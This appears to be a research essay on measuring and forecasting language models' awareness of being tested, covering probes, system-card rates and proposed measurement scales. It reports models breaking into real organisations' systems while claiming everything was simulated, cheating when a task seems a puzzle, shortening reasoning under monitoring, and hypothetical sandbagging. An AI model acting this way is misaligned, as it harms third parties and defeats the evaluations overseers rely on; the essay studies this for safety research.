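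Transcript tests are also becoming specific to each model, even though every model could read the same transcripts. Li and colleagues collect new test transcripts for each model instead of reusing old ones, so that each model judges behaviour like its own. This makes the measurement more realistic and reduces bias from other models' styles. But two models with different scores have then judged different transcripts, which may explain part of the difference.

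A fixed collection would be better for fitting a trend. Researchers could give the same thousand transcripts and questions to every new model for several years. The results would be directly comparable, and the test would need no new human work after the first year. Researchers could also test older models, as long as their developers kept them available.

Scoring successive models on a fixed set of tests would show how well they recognise tests from one particular year. But developers want to know when models will recognise the tests they are building now, which they design to be harder to recognise than earlier ones. The chance that a model recognises a test depends on both the model and the test, so a forecast would need a measure of how realistic the tests are, on a scale that stays comparable as the tests improve.

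## Signs of evaluation awareness in model activity and reasoning

Besides asking a model whether it is being tested, researchers look for signs of evaluation awareness in its internal activity and in the reasoning it writes while it works.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in successive layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to detect one kind of information, such as whether a prompt looks like a test.

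To build a probe, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that are nearly identical, except that one suggests a test and the other suggests ordinary use, or deployment. They then subtract one set of average activations from the other:

v = mean activations for test prompts − mean activations for deployment prompts

The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie in the direction of v. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for test prompts and (1, 1) for deployment prompts. The difference is (2, 0), so the probe would use only the first activation. Researchers build a probe at every layer and measure how well each one separates new test prompts from new deployment prompts, usually by AUC.

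*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* applied this method to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The paper's simplest training prompts ask the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, with "yes" as the answer in one copy and "no" in the other. The probe had an AUC of 0.82 on prompts from SAD. A random direction scored 0.52 and prompt length alone 0.58, so the probe detected more than length.

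A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two sets of prompts, but the model may not use this information, and the information may not be about testing. If most of the test prompts were about law and most of the others were about cooking, a probe that detected only the topic would seem to detect tests.

### A power law with one family left out

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same training and test prompts to compare models of different sizes. They report on 15 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The models belong to four families: Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS. Larger models generally had stronger signals at their best layer, and Chaudhary and colleagues concluded that evaluation awareness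 follows a power law:

y = cN^k

Here y is the strength of the signal, N is the number of parameters, and c and k are constants. Every tenfold increase in size would then multiply the signal by the same factor, so developers could forecast a model's evaluation awareness before training it.

The evidence for this formula is weak. The paper draws a smoothed line through the points but gives no exponent or margin of error, and doesn't compare the power law with other curves. It names only ten models in the four families, so the count of 15 may include models that the main analysis left out. The largest model has 70 billion parameters, and the next largest has 27 billion.

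The scale also has a ceiling, because Chaudhary and colleagues measured the signal as the distance between the AUC and 0.5, and that distance can't exceed 0.5. If a tenfold increase in size raised it from 0.2 to 0.3, two more increases by the same factor would raise it to 0.45 and then to an impossible 0.68. The distance also ignores direction, so a probe that ranks deployment prompts as more test-like than real tests counts as much as one that ranks them correctly.

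The main analysis leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose signal did not grow with size. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded them because they showed anomalous patterns and because earlier research had suggested that the models had seen some benchmarks in training. The Qwen results are published in an appendix, but leaving out a family partly because its results look anomalous makes the agreement among the remaining families less convincing.

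#### More sizes within each family

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table shows the AUC at each model's best layer and how far through the model that layer is.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUC | Position of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
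| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 33%, 96%, 97%, 56%, 2%, 3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 89%, 98%, 30% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 38%, 43% |

No family shows a steady rise. With 400 test prompts, random error is about ±0.05, so the differences among the three largest Qwen models could be noise, but the decline in Gemma 2 is too large to be noise. The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, scored 0.87 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.82 with the same training and test prompts, but few people would conclude that the smaller model is more aware of being tested.

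Manek's results show that the trend Chaudhary and colleagues found isn't universal. They don't directly contradict it, because the only family in both studies is the one Chaudhary and colleagues left out.

The position of the best layer makes the signal harder to interpret. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the whole context abstractly from an early stage, while smaller ones need more processing to combine local clues. Another explanation is that a probe this early can use little more than which words a prompt contains. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 48 layers, so a position of 2% is at the very start, where the model has hardly begun to relate words to each other.

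Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The smallest Gemma model was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%, which is about chance. The Llama model with the best probe score was also at chance, and gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. The strength of a probe's signal therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model can report.

### When familiar text looks like awareness

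Most of the prompts researchers use as examples of tests come from published benchmarks. If a benchmark was in a model's training data, the model's activations may differ on those prompts because the text is familiar. A probe could then separate those prompts from deployment prompts very well, even though the model might not recognise a new test.

Copies and discussions of a benchmark accumulate online after its publication, so later models are more likely to have seen it in training. Their evaluation awareness scores could therefore rise every year even if their ability to recognise unfamiliar tests stayed the same.

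Manek tested in two ways whether the models were already familiar with the SAD questions. One test gave each model the first 60% of a question and compared its continuation with the real ending. The overlap was low for every model, between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other test compared how well each model predicted the test prompts and similar prompts from elsewhere in SAD. Every model predicted the test prompts less well, whereas a model that had memorised them should have predicted them better.

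These results make word-for-word memorisation unlikely and weaken the case for excluding Qwen. But the comparison prompts partly overlapped with the test prompts, and neither check can detect a general familiarity with writing about AI tests. Such familiarity is harder to separate from awareness than memorisation of 400 questions would be, because a model that has read many descriptions of how researchers test AI has learned something real about its situation.

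### Why a trend over size is not a trend over time

A power law in model size would forecast awareness over time only if we also knew how size will change, and what else will change with it. If A is the measured awareness and N is the number of parameters, then roughly:

yearly change in A = (change in A per doubling of N) × (doublings of N per year) + (yearly change in A at a fixed size)

Probe studies across model sizes estimate only the first factor. The second is unknown because companies often keep the size of their best models secret. Chaudhary and colleagues add that many of these models use only some of their parameters for each word, so it isn't clear whether to plot the total parameter count or only the number used.

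The last term could be the largest. Models of the same size improve from year to year because of better training data and methods, and METR's trend captures these gains because it uses release dates. A comparable probe study would have to apply the same measurement to models released over several years. Comparing five sizes from one family would miss these gains, because a developer usually releases them at about the same time.

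Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) show in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that the last term isn't zero. They tested Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. With the number of parameters fixed, the probe's signal was already present after the models had learned to predict text, became clearer once they had learned to follow instructions, and then stayed about the same.

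### Representation, statements and influence

Heidari and colleagues also tested whether the probe's signal predicts what a model writes. They used six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real user requests with an AUC above 0.7 in at least one layer.

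The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers per model to prompts from the honesty benchmark and had GPT-5.4 rate each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour strategically). The share of answers scoring above 0 ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron 49B to 6.1% for Olmo 3 32B.

The two measures also matched poorly on individual prompts. The correlation between how test-like a prompt's activations were and how often the model mentioned tests was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. For four of the six models, a random direction did better at its best layer. A probe that detected the suspicion a model later writes down should have produced a stronger correlation.

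Adding the probe's direction to a model's activations did change what the model wrote, which is better evidence than an AUC alone. When Heidari and colleagues pushed Qwen3 8B towards the test side, its average rating rose by up to 1.5 points. The two Olmo models rose by about 0.7 and 0.2. But strong pushes can also damage a model's output, and a forced change doesn't show that the same direction causes the model's suspicions when it isn't steered. Because the link between the measures is so weak, a trend in probe signals would be little help in predicting future rates of verbalised awareness.

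### Rates in the developers' system cards

Verbalised evaluation awareness is easier to count in models that write out their reasoning. Developers publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an early prominent case, in which Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model often recognised tests and, during one, told the testers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

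Since then, several cards have reported increases. Only a few comparisons use the same test and the same counting rule for both models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two, the second from the evaluation company Apollo Research:

| Test | What counts | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks | Runs whose reasoning shows evaluation awareness | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | 9.6% |
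| Apollo's six test environments, at "xhigh" reasoning effort | Samples whose reasoning expresses awareness of evaluation | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | 41.1% |

Both rates rose, but the two rows can't be combined into one series because they use different tests and different earlier models. Each row also has only two points, too few to show the shape of a trend. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra 69 days apart. If the rate in the coding simulation kept growing exponentially at the pace it did between those cards, it would double every 39 days and reach 100% in January 2027. With linear growth, it would reach 100% in March 2029.

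Cards from other developers use different measures. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated behaviour tests. Google DeepMind has rated Gemini's reasoning from 0 to 5 for signs that the model sees a scenario as artificial. The scale covers role-play and fiction as well as tests, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

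OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes that without a change of course, future Astra models will always be aware of tests. The increase is in the same direction as in the table, but forecasters can't plot "more signs" without a number.

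### What moves the rate while ability stays fixed

#### The realism of the test

GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks and 41.1% of Apollo's samples. Apollo tested a near-final version of the model, so much of the difference probably comes from the tests. OpenAI based its tasks on real work by its employees, while Apollo built scenarios designed to elicit deception or sabotage.

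A developer that makes its tests more realistic every year could report a constant rate of evaluation awareness while its models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI measured the realism of its simulation separately by showing GPT-5.6 Sol one real run and one simulated run and asking which was real. It picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Publishing such a figure with every rate would help readers compare rates over time, although the judging model's ability would also have to stay the same.

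The conclusion about realism can also depend on what is counted. Evaluation awareness appeared in 0.76% of the original coding sessions and 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs, though the original sessions came from several models. OpenAI also counts "verbalised metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Rates of metagaming were almost identical in real use and in the simulation, which OpenAI took as evidence that the simulation was realistic.

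#### Training and style

Anthropic attributed the rise for Mythos Preview mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests. A refusal adds to the count if the model says the request looks like a test, but not if the model has the same suspicion and declines without giving a reason.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the share of answers with any sign of evaluation awareness rose over the course of training, from 0.9% after the first stage to 3.4% after instruction training and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Some of the last increase may have come from the final version writing out more of its reasoning.

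#### The length of visible reasoning

When Apollo raised Astra's reasoning effort from "xhigh" to "max", the rate rose from 41.1% to 50.6%. This 9.5-point increase is about 70% as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra at the same effort.

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to mention a test. If each page of reasoning independently has a 5% chance of containing such a remark, the chance of at least one in n pages is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 23% for five pages, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. More reasoning may also help a model notice real clues, and we can't separate these effects using the rate alone.

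Visible reasoning can also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and that it has more control over the reasoning it does write. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make the reasoning disproportionately short. A future model could recognise more tests but mention fewer of them, so a fall in the rate of mentions wouldn't necessarily mean that evaluation awareness had fallen.

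Developers can partly check for evaluation awareness by analysing a model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behaviour tests, an analysis of Mythos Preview's activations found signs that it was considering whether it was being tested. Developers could track this figure even if models stopped writing down their suspicions, but they would first have to show that the method measures the same thing in each new model. Manek's results suggest that this is difficult, since even the best place in a model to look for these signs changes from one model to the next.

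### When a model takes reality for a test

The rate of verbalised awareness measures how often a model says it suspects a test while being tested. To measure how well the model can tell tests from real use, we also need to know how often it says this in real use. Suppose two models each mention a test in half of all tests, but one also does so in 5% of real sessions and the other in 45%. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with equal spread in both settings, their AUCs for telling tests from real use are about 0.88 and 0.54, even though their rates of verbalised awareness are the same.

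Mistakes of this second kind caused harm in 2026. Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills by having them break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reported in July that its prompts had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, the machines were connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

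In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of four such incidents, which involved four models and seven runs. It examined three of the incidents in depth:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated.
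- An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it realised its mistake and stopped the attack.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding run, they were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system, so these models did not simply lack the ability to recognise real systems. Anthropic also edited the run to make the evidence clearer and restarted the model from that point. Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

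Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn this explanation, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. Counts of verbalised awareness also depend on models' statements about what they believe.

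We can't estimate from these incidents how often models mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic found them by searching for harm, so its search would have missed cases where a model wrongly suspected a simulation but did nothing wrong. The prompts had also falsely told the models that they were in a simulation, which makes their mistake different from that of a model that reaches the same conclusion without such a prompt.

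Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so their statements would be counted as recognising a test if evaluation awareness were measured by what models verbalise. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement when it was on the real internet, and the statement alone doesn't show whether a model inferred that its environment was simulated or assumed it.

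### When recognition does not improve behaviour

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found that Gemini doesn't reliably behave better when it recognises that a scenario is artificial. In one of the three sets of scenarios they studied, the model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and the hints it gets are wrong 30% of the time. The instructions forbid cheating, but the model can open the file that contains the answer.

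A second AI model rated Gemini's reasoning for signs that it saw the scenario as artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in the runs with clear signs as it did overall. What mattered more was the kind of artificial setting it described:

| What Gemini's reasoning took the scenario for | Unethical actions compared with Gemini's overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap designed to provoke a violation | Fewer |
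| A test of safety or ethics | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of skill | More |
| A simulation or role-play without real consequences | More |

Google DeepMind doesn't claim that these interpretations caused the behaviour. A model already inclined to cheat might describe the task as a puzzle to justify cheating, as Mythos 5 seems to have done with its simulation. The researchers think this is less likely for Gemini, because most such tests judge a model by its actions, so calling the task a puzzle wouldn't help it pass. They chose the three sets partly because Gemini's results on them were striking, so the rates don't represent its general behaviour.

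Google DeepMind cites evidence from Anthropic that a Claude Opus model misbehaved less when it mentioned being tested, and more when researchers changed its activations to suppress such thoughts. But in OpenAI's coding simulation, mentions of being tested explained little of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour overall, and 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested.

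A single rate of evaluation awareness therefore combines suspicions that can have opposite effects on test results. If the rate doubled, the results might make models look worse than they are in real use, because the models more often saw tests as puzzles, or better, because they more often recognised safety tests.

The effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour can also change abruptly from one model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's models often cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. For its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. The result was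 a surprise because four days earlier peralice had published a post arguing that models often don't stop cheating even when they are obviously being tested.

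## Applying the four properties to situational awareness

Telling tests from real use is the part of situational awareness most likely to support a trend line, because its questions have right answers and every model can attempt the same ones. But nobody has published an outside unit, a success curve or a growth rate for it. Researchers have published a general recipe for anchoring an ability, a theory of detection, and some measurements of how realistic tests are. The units and worked examples built from these are still untested proposals.

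### A precedent from reading tests

Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier ability scale with an outside anchor, the Lexile scale for reading. Stenner (1996), in *Measuring Reading Comprehension with the Lexile Framework*, describes how it works. A computer predicts a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and how common its words are:

difficulty = 9.82 × (log of mean sentence length) − 2.15 × (mean log word frequency) − constant

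The result is in units of log-odds, as in Rasch's model. To find the weights, Stenner's team gave test questions to about 3,000 students. On the 262 questions they kept, predicted and actual difficulty correlated at 0.97 after statistical corrections.

The team then fixed the scale using two familiar kinds of text, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a thermometer's scale. It set first reading books at 200 and an encyclopedia at 1,200, which makes one unit of log-odds equal to 180 Lexiles. A reader's score is the level of text at which the reader should answer 75% of the questions correctly. If the text is 180 Lexiles easier, Rasch's model predicts about 89%.

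Because difficulty depends on the text and not on other readers' answers, a score keeps its meaning when the questions change. A scale for how well an AI recognises tests would similarly need a property of each scenario that researchers can measure without asking any AI.

The Lexile scale also has limits that such a scale would probably share. The equation didn't work for poetry, recipes or shopping lists, so the team restricted it to continuous prose. And sentence length predicts difficulty without causing it, so shortening the sentences can make a text harder to read. Similarly, a tool for submitting answers may be a good sign that a scenario is easy to recognise, but removing the tool won't necessarily make the scenario hard to recognise.

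### Three possible units

#### The time a skilled analyst needs

The closest equivalent of METR's unit is the time a skilled analyst needs to work out whether a session is a test, given the same prompt, files and tool results as the model. A clumsy test might take a minute to recognize, while one whose only flaw is a log file with dates that don't match the emails might take an hour.

Time is a ratio scale, and these baselines would take fewer hours of human work than METR's. If five analysts attempted each of 300 scenarios, at an average of 24 minutes per attempt, the work would take 600 hours, about a quarter of the total in METR's 2025 study.

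Timing is harder to define here than for software. A programmer is finished when the program works, but an analyst who says "test" after a minute may have guessed. Researchers could instead give analysts different time limits, and define the length of a group of similar scenarios as the limit at which 75% of the answers are right. Some groups might have no length, because analysts could run out of things to check before reaching 75%.

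Analyst time could also be a poor guide to what AIs find difficult. Comparing the dates in 500 files might take a person all day and an AI a few seconds. Researchers would have to check for this with Nguyen and Fithian's plot of difficulty against the outside measure before trusting any horizon given in analyst minutes.

#### The weight of the evidence

A scenario's difficulty might instead depend on how much evidence it contains. Suppose 20% of tests but only 2% of real sessions mention a company with an obviously made-up web address. Finding such an address multiplies the odds that a session is a test by ten. Alan Turing called this amount of evidence a ban, and the number of bans is the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Two independent clues of this strength add up to two bans, which would turn even odds into odds of 100 to 1.

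A model's score would be the weight of evidence at which it answers correctly 75% of the time, so better models would have lower scores. Zero has a clear meaning, since a scenario with zero bans of evidence gives no reason to favor either answer.

This unit has a serious drawback for forecasting because scores cannot fall below about 0.48 bans. Even a perfect reasoner needs that much evidence to reach odds of 3 to 1, which is what being right 75% of the time means. A model that now needs three bans could therefore halve its score fewer than three times before reaching that limit.

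Someone would also have to know how common each clue is in real use, and only AI companies have good data on that. Finally, the weight of evidence doesn't account for how hard a clue is to find, so a decisive clue counts the same whether it is in the first line of the prompt or in the last of a thousand files.

#### The labour of building a test

Developers mostly want to know how much work their next tests will take. One could measure a model's situational awareness by the labour needed to build a test that it can't recognise. For example, a test could count as unrecognisable if the model, given one test session and one real session, picks out the test less than 60% of the time. Labour has a true zero and no obvious upper limit.

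Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, with computing power in place of human labour. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates its surroundings for the model being tested. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts each step, a copy of the tested model explains how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the most realistic version.

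They measured the result by the realism win rate, which is how often the tested model finds the audit more realistic than a real session. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. With eleven rounds of refinement per step, the rate rose from 66% to 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 12% to 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.7. Fooling Haiku 4.5 therefore needs no refinement, while eleven rounds per step were not enough to fool the two larger models.

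The price depends on the builder as well as the tested model, so it will fall as computing gets cheaper and auditors improve, even if the model stays the same. A builder can also make a test more realistic by leaving out what it was supposed to test. For GPT-5.5, refinement lowered the score for how well audits followed their instructions from 0.88 to 0.73, although the gains in realism persisted in the audits that did follow their instructions.

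A new method can also suddenly change how much effort it takes to make a test realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from real sessions and continues them, so the builder doesn't have to create much of the realism.

Analyst time is the best of the three for tracking a trend, because it is the only one whose meaning doesn't depend on the current state of AI tools or on how companies' users behave. The labour figure would be useful for planning next year's budget, but its trend would combine progress in models with progress in building tests.

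### Removing the ceiling from the score

Converting AUCs into separations removes the ceiling from a test-recognition score. The conversion comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people recognise faint signals or familiar words.

The theory assumes that every session gives the model some amount of suspicion, and that the model says "test" when the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from session to session, but it is higher on average for tests. Psychologists call the separation between the two averages d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019), in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, give the relation to the AUC:

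AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the distance between the averages, and σ is the spread for tests when the spread for real sessions is 1. If the spreads are equal, σ is 1 and μ is d′, which gives the formula behind the earlier table of separations:

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

AUCs of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.99 then become 0.95, 1.81 and 3.29.

The same conversion works for realism win rates, because the share of pairs that a model sorts correctly is an AUC. The table shows the converted results for the main experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, which used a lighter form of refinement. This refinement used about as much computing as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235.

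| Model | Win rate before refinement | Win rate after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 3.3 | 2.2 |

In percentage points, refinement seems to have worked three times as well against Sonnet 4.6 as against GPT-5.5, but in d′ it worked slightly better against GPT-5.5. The d′ comparison is rough, since rounding alone means a reported win rate of 1% could correspond to any d′ from 3.1 to 3.6.

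#### Ability and willingness to say "test"

Signal detection theory also separates a model's ability from its threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses it to study when language models decide to act, with these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

In test recognition, H would be the share of tests that the model labels as tests, and F would be the share of real sessions that it labels as tests. Here z is Φ⁻¹, and c is the position of the threshold.

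Suppose one model flags 50% of tests and 5% of real sessions, and its successor flags 80% and 21%. The share of tests flagged has risen by 30 percentage points, but d′ is about 1.6 for both models. The successor flags sessions more readily but is no better at telling tests from real sessions. A rate measured only on tests would make this look like a gain in ability.

#### Limits of d′

Even a score with no upper limit, such as d′, needs enough data to measure differences between high-scoring models. Li and colleagues used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, which form 137,529 pairs. If a model ranked every pair correctly, its AUC would be 1 and its d′ infinite. If it ranked a single real transcript as more test-like than every test, its AUC would be 0.997 and its d′ about 3.9. Because one transcript can change the score this much, this collection can't measure differences between models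 much above that level.

The equal spreads are also an assumption. Selker and colleagues note that in memory research, the spread is often larger for the items people are supposed to recognise. If suspicion varied 1.5 times as much among tests as among real sessions, an AUC of 0.90 would mean a distance of 2.3 instead of 1.8.

And d′ has no outside anchor, because it depends on the particular collection of transcripts.

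### A success curve that allows for guessing

Analyst time and a success curve could provide the anchor that measurements of situational awareness lack. Researchers would show the model pairs of sessions, one test and one real, and ask which is the test. Because each pair contains only one test, a model can't score well by calling everything a test.

A model that guesses is right half the time, so METR's curve, which falls to zero on long tasks, would be wrong here. Researchers who study perception have the same problem. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the general curve they use, which includes a guessing rate of 0.5 for two-choice questions. Applied to METR's formula, the correction gives:

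p = 0.5 + 0.5σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time an analyst needs for the pair, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, p is 0.75, so the horizon is set at 75% correct. Perception experiments conventionally use the same threshold, including those in *Perception of saccadic reaction time*, a study of eye movements.

In this invented example, Model A has a horizon of 8 minutes, Model B has a horizon of 64 minutes, and both have a slope of 2/3.

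| Analyst time | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 75% | 90% |
| 64 minutes | 60% | 75% |

To recover the horizon from such results, researchers would first correct the scores for guessing. A score of 90% is 40 points above chance out of a possible 50, so Model A recognises 80% of the one-minute tests without guessing. Its odds of recognising a test are therefore 4 to 1 at one minute, 1 to 1 at 8 minutes and 1 to 4 at 64 minutes. Each eightfold increase in analyst time divides the odds by four.

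Model B's horizon is eight times as long as Model A's, or three doublings, but its average score over all three lengths is only 12 points higher, at 87% compared with 75%.

Without the correction, METR's ordinary curve, fitted to the same results, would give Model A a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, even though that model does little better than a coin toss on tests that take an analyst one hour. Model B's horizon would be a little over seven hours, and the ratio between the two horizons would shrink from eight to about three.

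Guessing also makes the measurement less precise. Near the horizon, each answer contains a third as much information about h as an answer on METR's tasks, so researchers would need three times as many scenarios for the same precision. To measure Model A's 60% to within five points, they would need about 370 different pairs of that length.

We don't know whether real results would follow a smooth curve. Models differ in which benchmarks they classify as tests, and they may also differ in which scenarios they find hard. Testing a dozen existing models on a few hundred scenarios with analyst times would be enough for a first check.

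### Ceilings set by the test

When a model fails one of METR's tasks, a better model can usually still succeed. But when a model fails to recognise a test, a better model may fail too, because a test can be so realistic that it contains no clues that it is a test.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats tests and real use as two probability distributions. The total variation distance between them, V, is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. No model can correctly tell tests from real sessions more than (1 + V)/2 of the time when the two are equally common.

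For example, suppose that 30% of tests and 10% of real sessions contain an unfinished file, and that the two are otherwise identical. V is then 0.2. The best strategy is to answer "test" when the file is there and "real" when it isn't. This is right for 30% of the tests and 90% of the real sessions, or 60% overall. Once a model scores 60%, later models cannot improve on it.

A levelling trend could therefore mean that models had stopped improving or that they had found every clue in the tests. Researchers could check for the second case by seeing whether models from different companies level off at the same score. They could also measure the ceiling more directly, using the method in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, which compares each audit's win rate with that of the real session it continues. The real session's win rate is a better standard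 than 50%, because some real sessions look more realistic than others. The paper also includes sessions with misbehaviour among the real examples, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal that a session is a test.

Most current tests are far from this ceiling. When Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first message of real coding sessions, the best single method still had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The task was real, so the clues must have come from the simulated surroundings.

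Some tests may also be impossible to disguise completely. A test of whether a model will sabotage its developer has to contain an opportunity for sabotage. Such opportunities are rare in ordinary work, so their presence is a clue that the model is being tested, even when the files and tools are realistic.

There is even less headroom in measuring a model's knowledge of fixed facts about itself. Once a model knows who trained it, which tools it has and when its training data end, there is little left to learn. A developer can also put most of these facts in the prompt. Tasks that require longer inferences would provide more headroom. Researchers could give a model a company's records, ask it which of the model's own earlier actions had caused a fault, and measure how long people take to do the same investigation. But success would depend heavily on general skill at investigating, which METR's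 tasks already measure in part.

### What a doubling time would need

Measuring the horizon in analyst minutes would give developers the forecast they want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best model's horizon is 8 minutes and doubles every six months. A test that takes an analyst 64 minutes is then three doublings away, so models would reach 75% on it in eighteen months.

Researchers would need a fixed collection of scenarios to estimate such a doubling time, kept private so that later models couldn't recognise the text from training. The collection would slowly go out of date, so testing both old and new models on a small number of new scenarios each year would help show whether the original scenarios still measured the same thing.

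They would also need several generations of models whose horizons cover a wide range. Suppose that six models came out at equal intervals and that each horizon had a typical error of half a doubling. The margin of error on the growth rate would be about 20% in either direction if the horizons ran from 1 minute to 64 minutes, but nearly 60% if they ran only from 1 minute to 4 minutes. METR's original trend covered almost twelve doublings.

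Old models can fill part of the gap, although Ahlqvist and colleagues warn that the closed models they tested may change or disappear.

#### Tests that become more realistic

A constant rate of recognition can hide progress in both models and tests. To separate the two, a company that rebuilds its tests every year would have to give each model both years' tests. In this invented example, each year's model recognises 75% of that year's tests:

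| | Tests built in 2026 | Tests built in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | 75% | 60% |
| 2027 model | 90% | 75% |

Each row shows how much harder the tests became, and each column shows how much the models improved. After correction for guessing, both changes are a factor of four in the odds.

Realism may not improve steadily enough to project, since a builder can raise it a lot at once by running the model inside the program that real users use. When Ahlqvist and colleagues did this in coding tests for Sonnet 4.6, the win rate rose from 9% to 21%. For four other models, it rose by only one to three points.

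### Models that hide what they know

If models hid what they knew, every measured horizon would be only a lower limit on the true one. If newer models hid more than older ones, the trend would also be misleading, and the measured horizon could stop growing just when developers most needed to know the true one.

A model that hid its ability by always giving the wrong answer would be easy to notice, because scoring far below 50% takes as much knowledge as scoring far above it. A more careful model would answer the easy scenarios correctly and the hard ones at random, and its results would look like those of a less able model.

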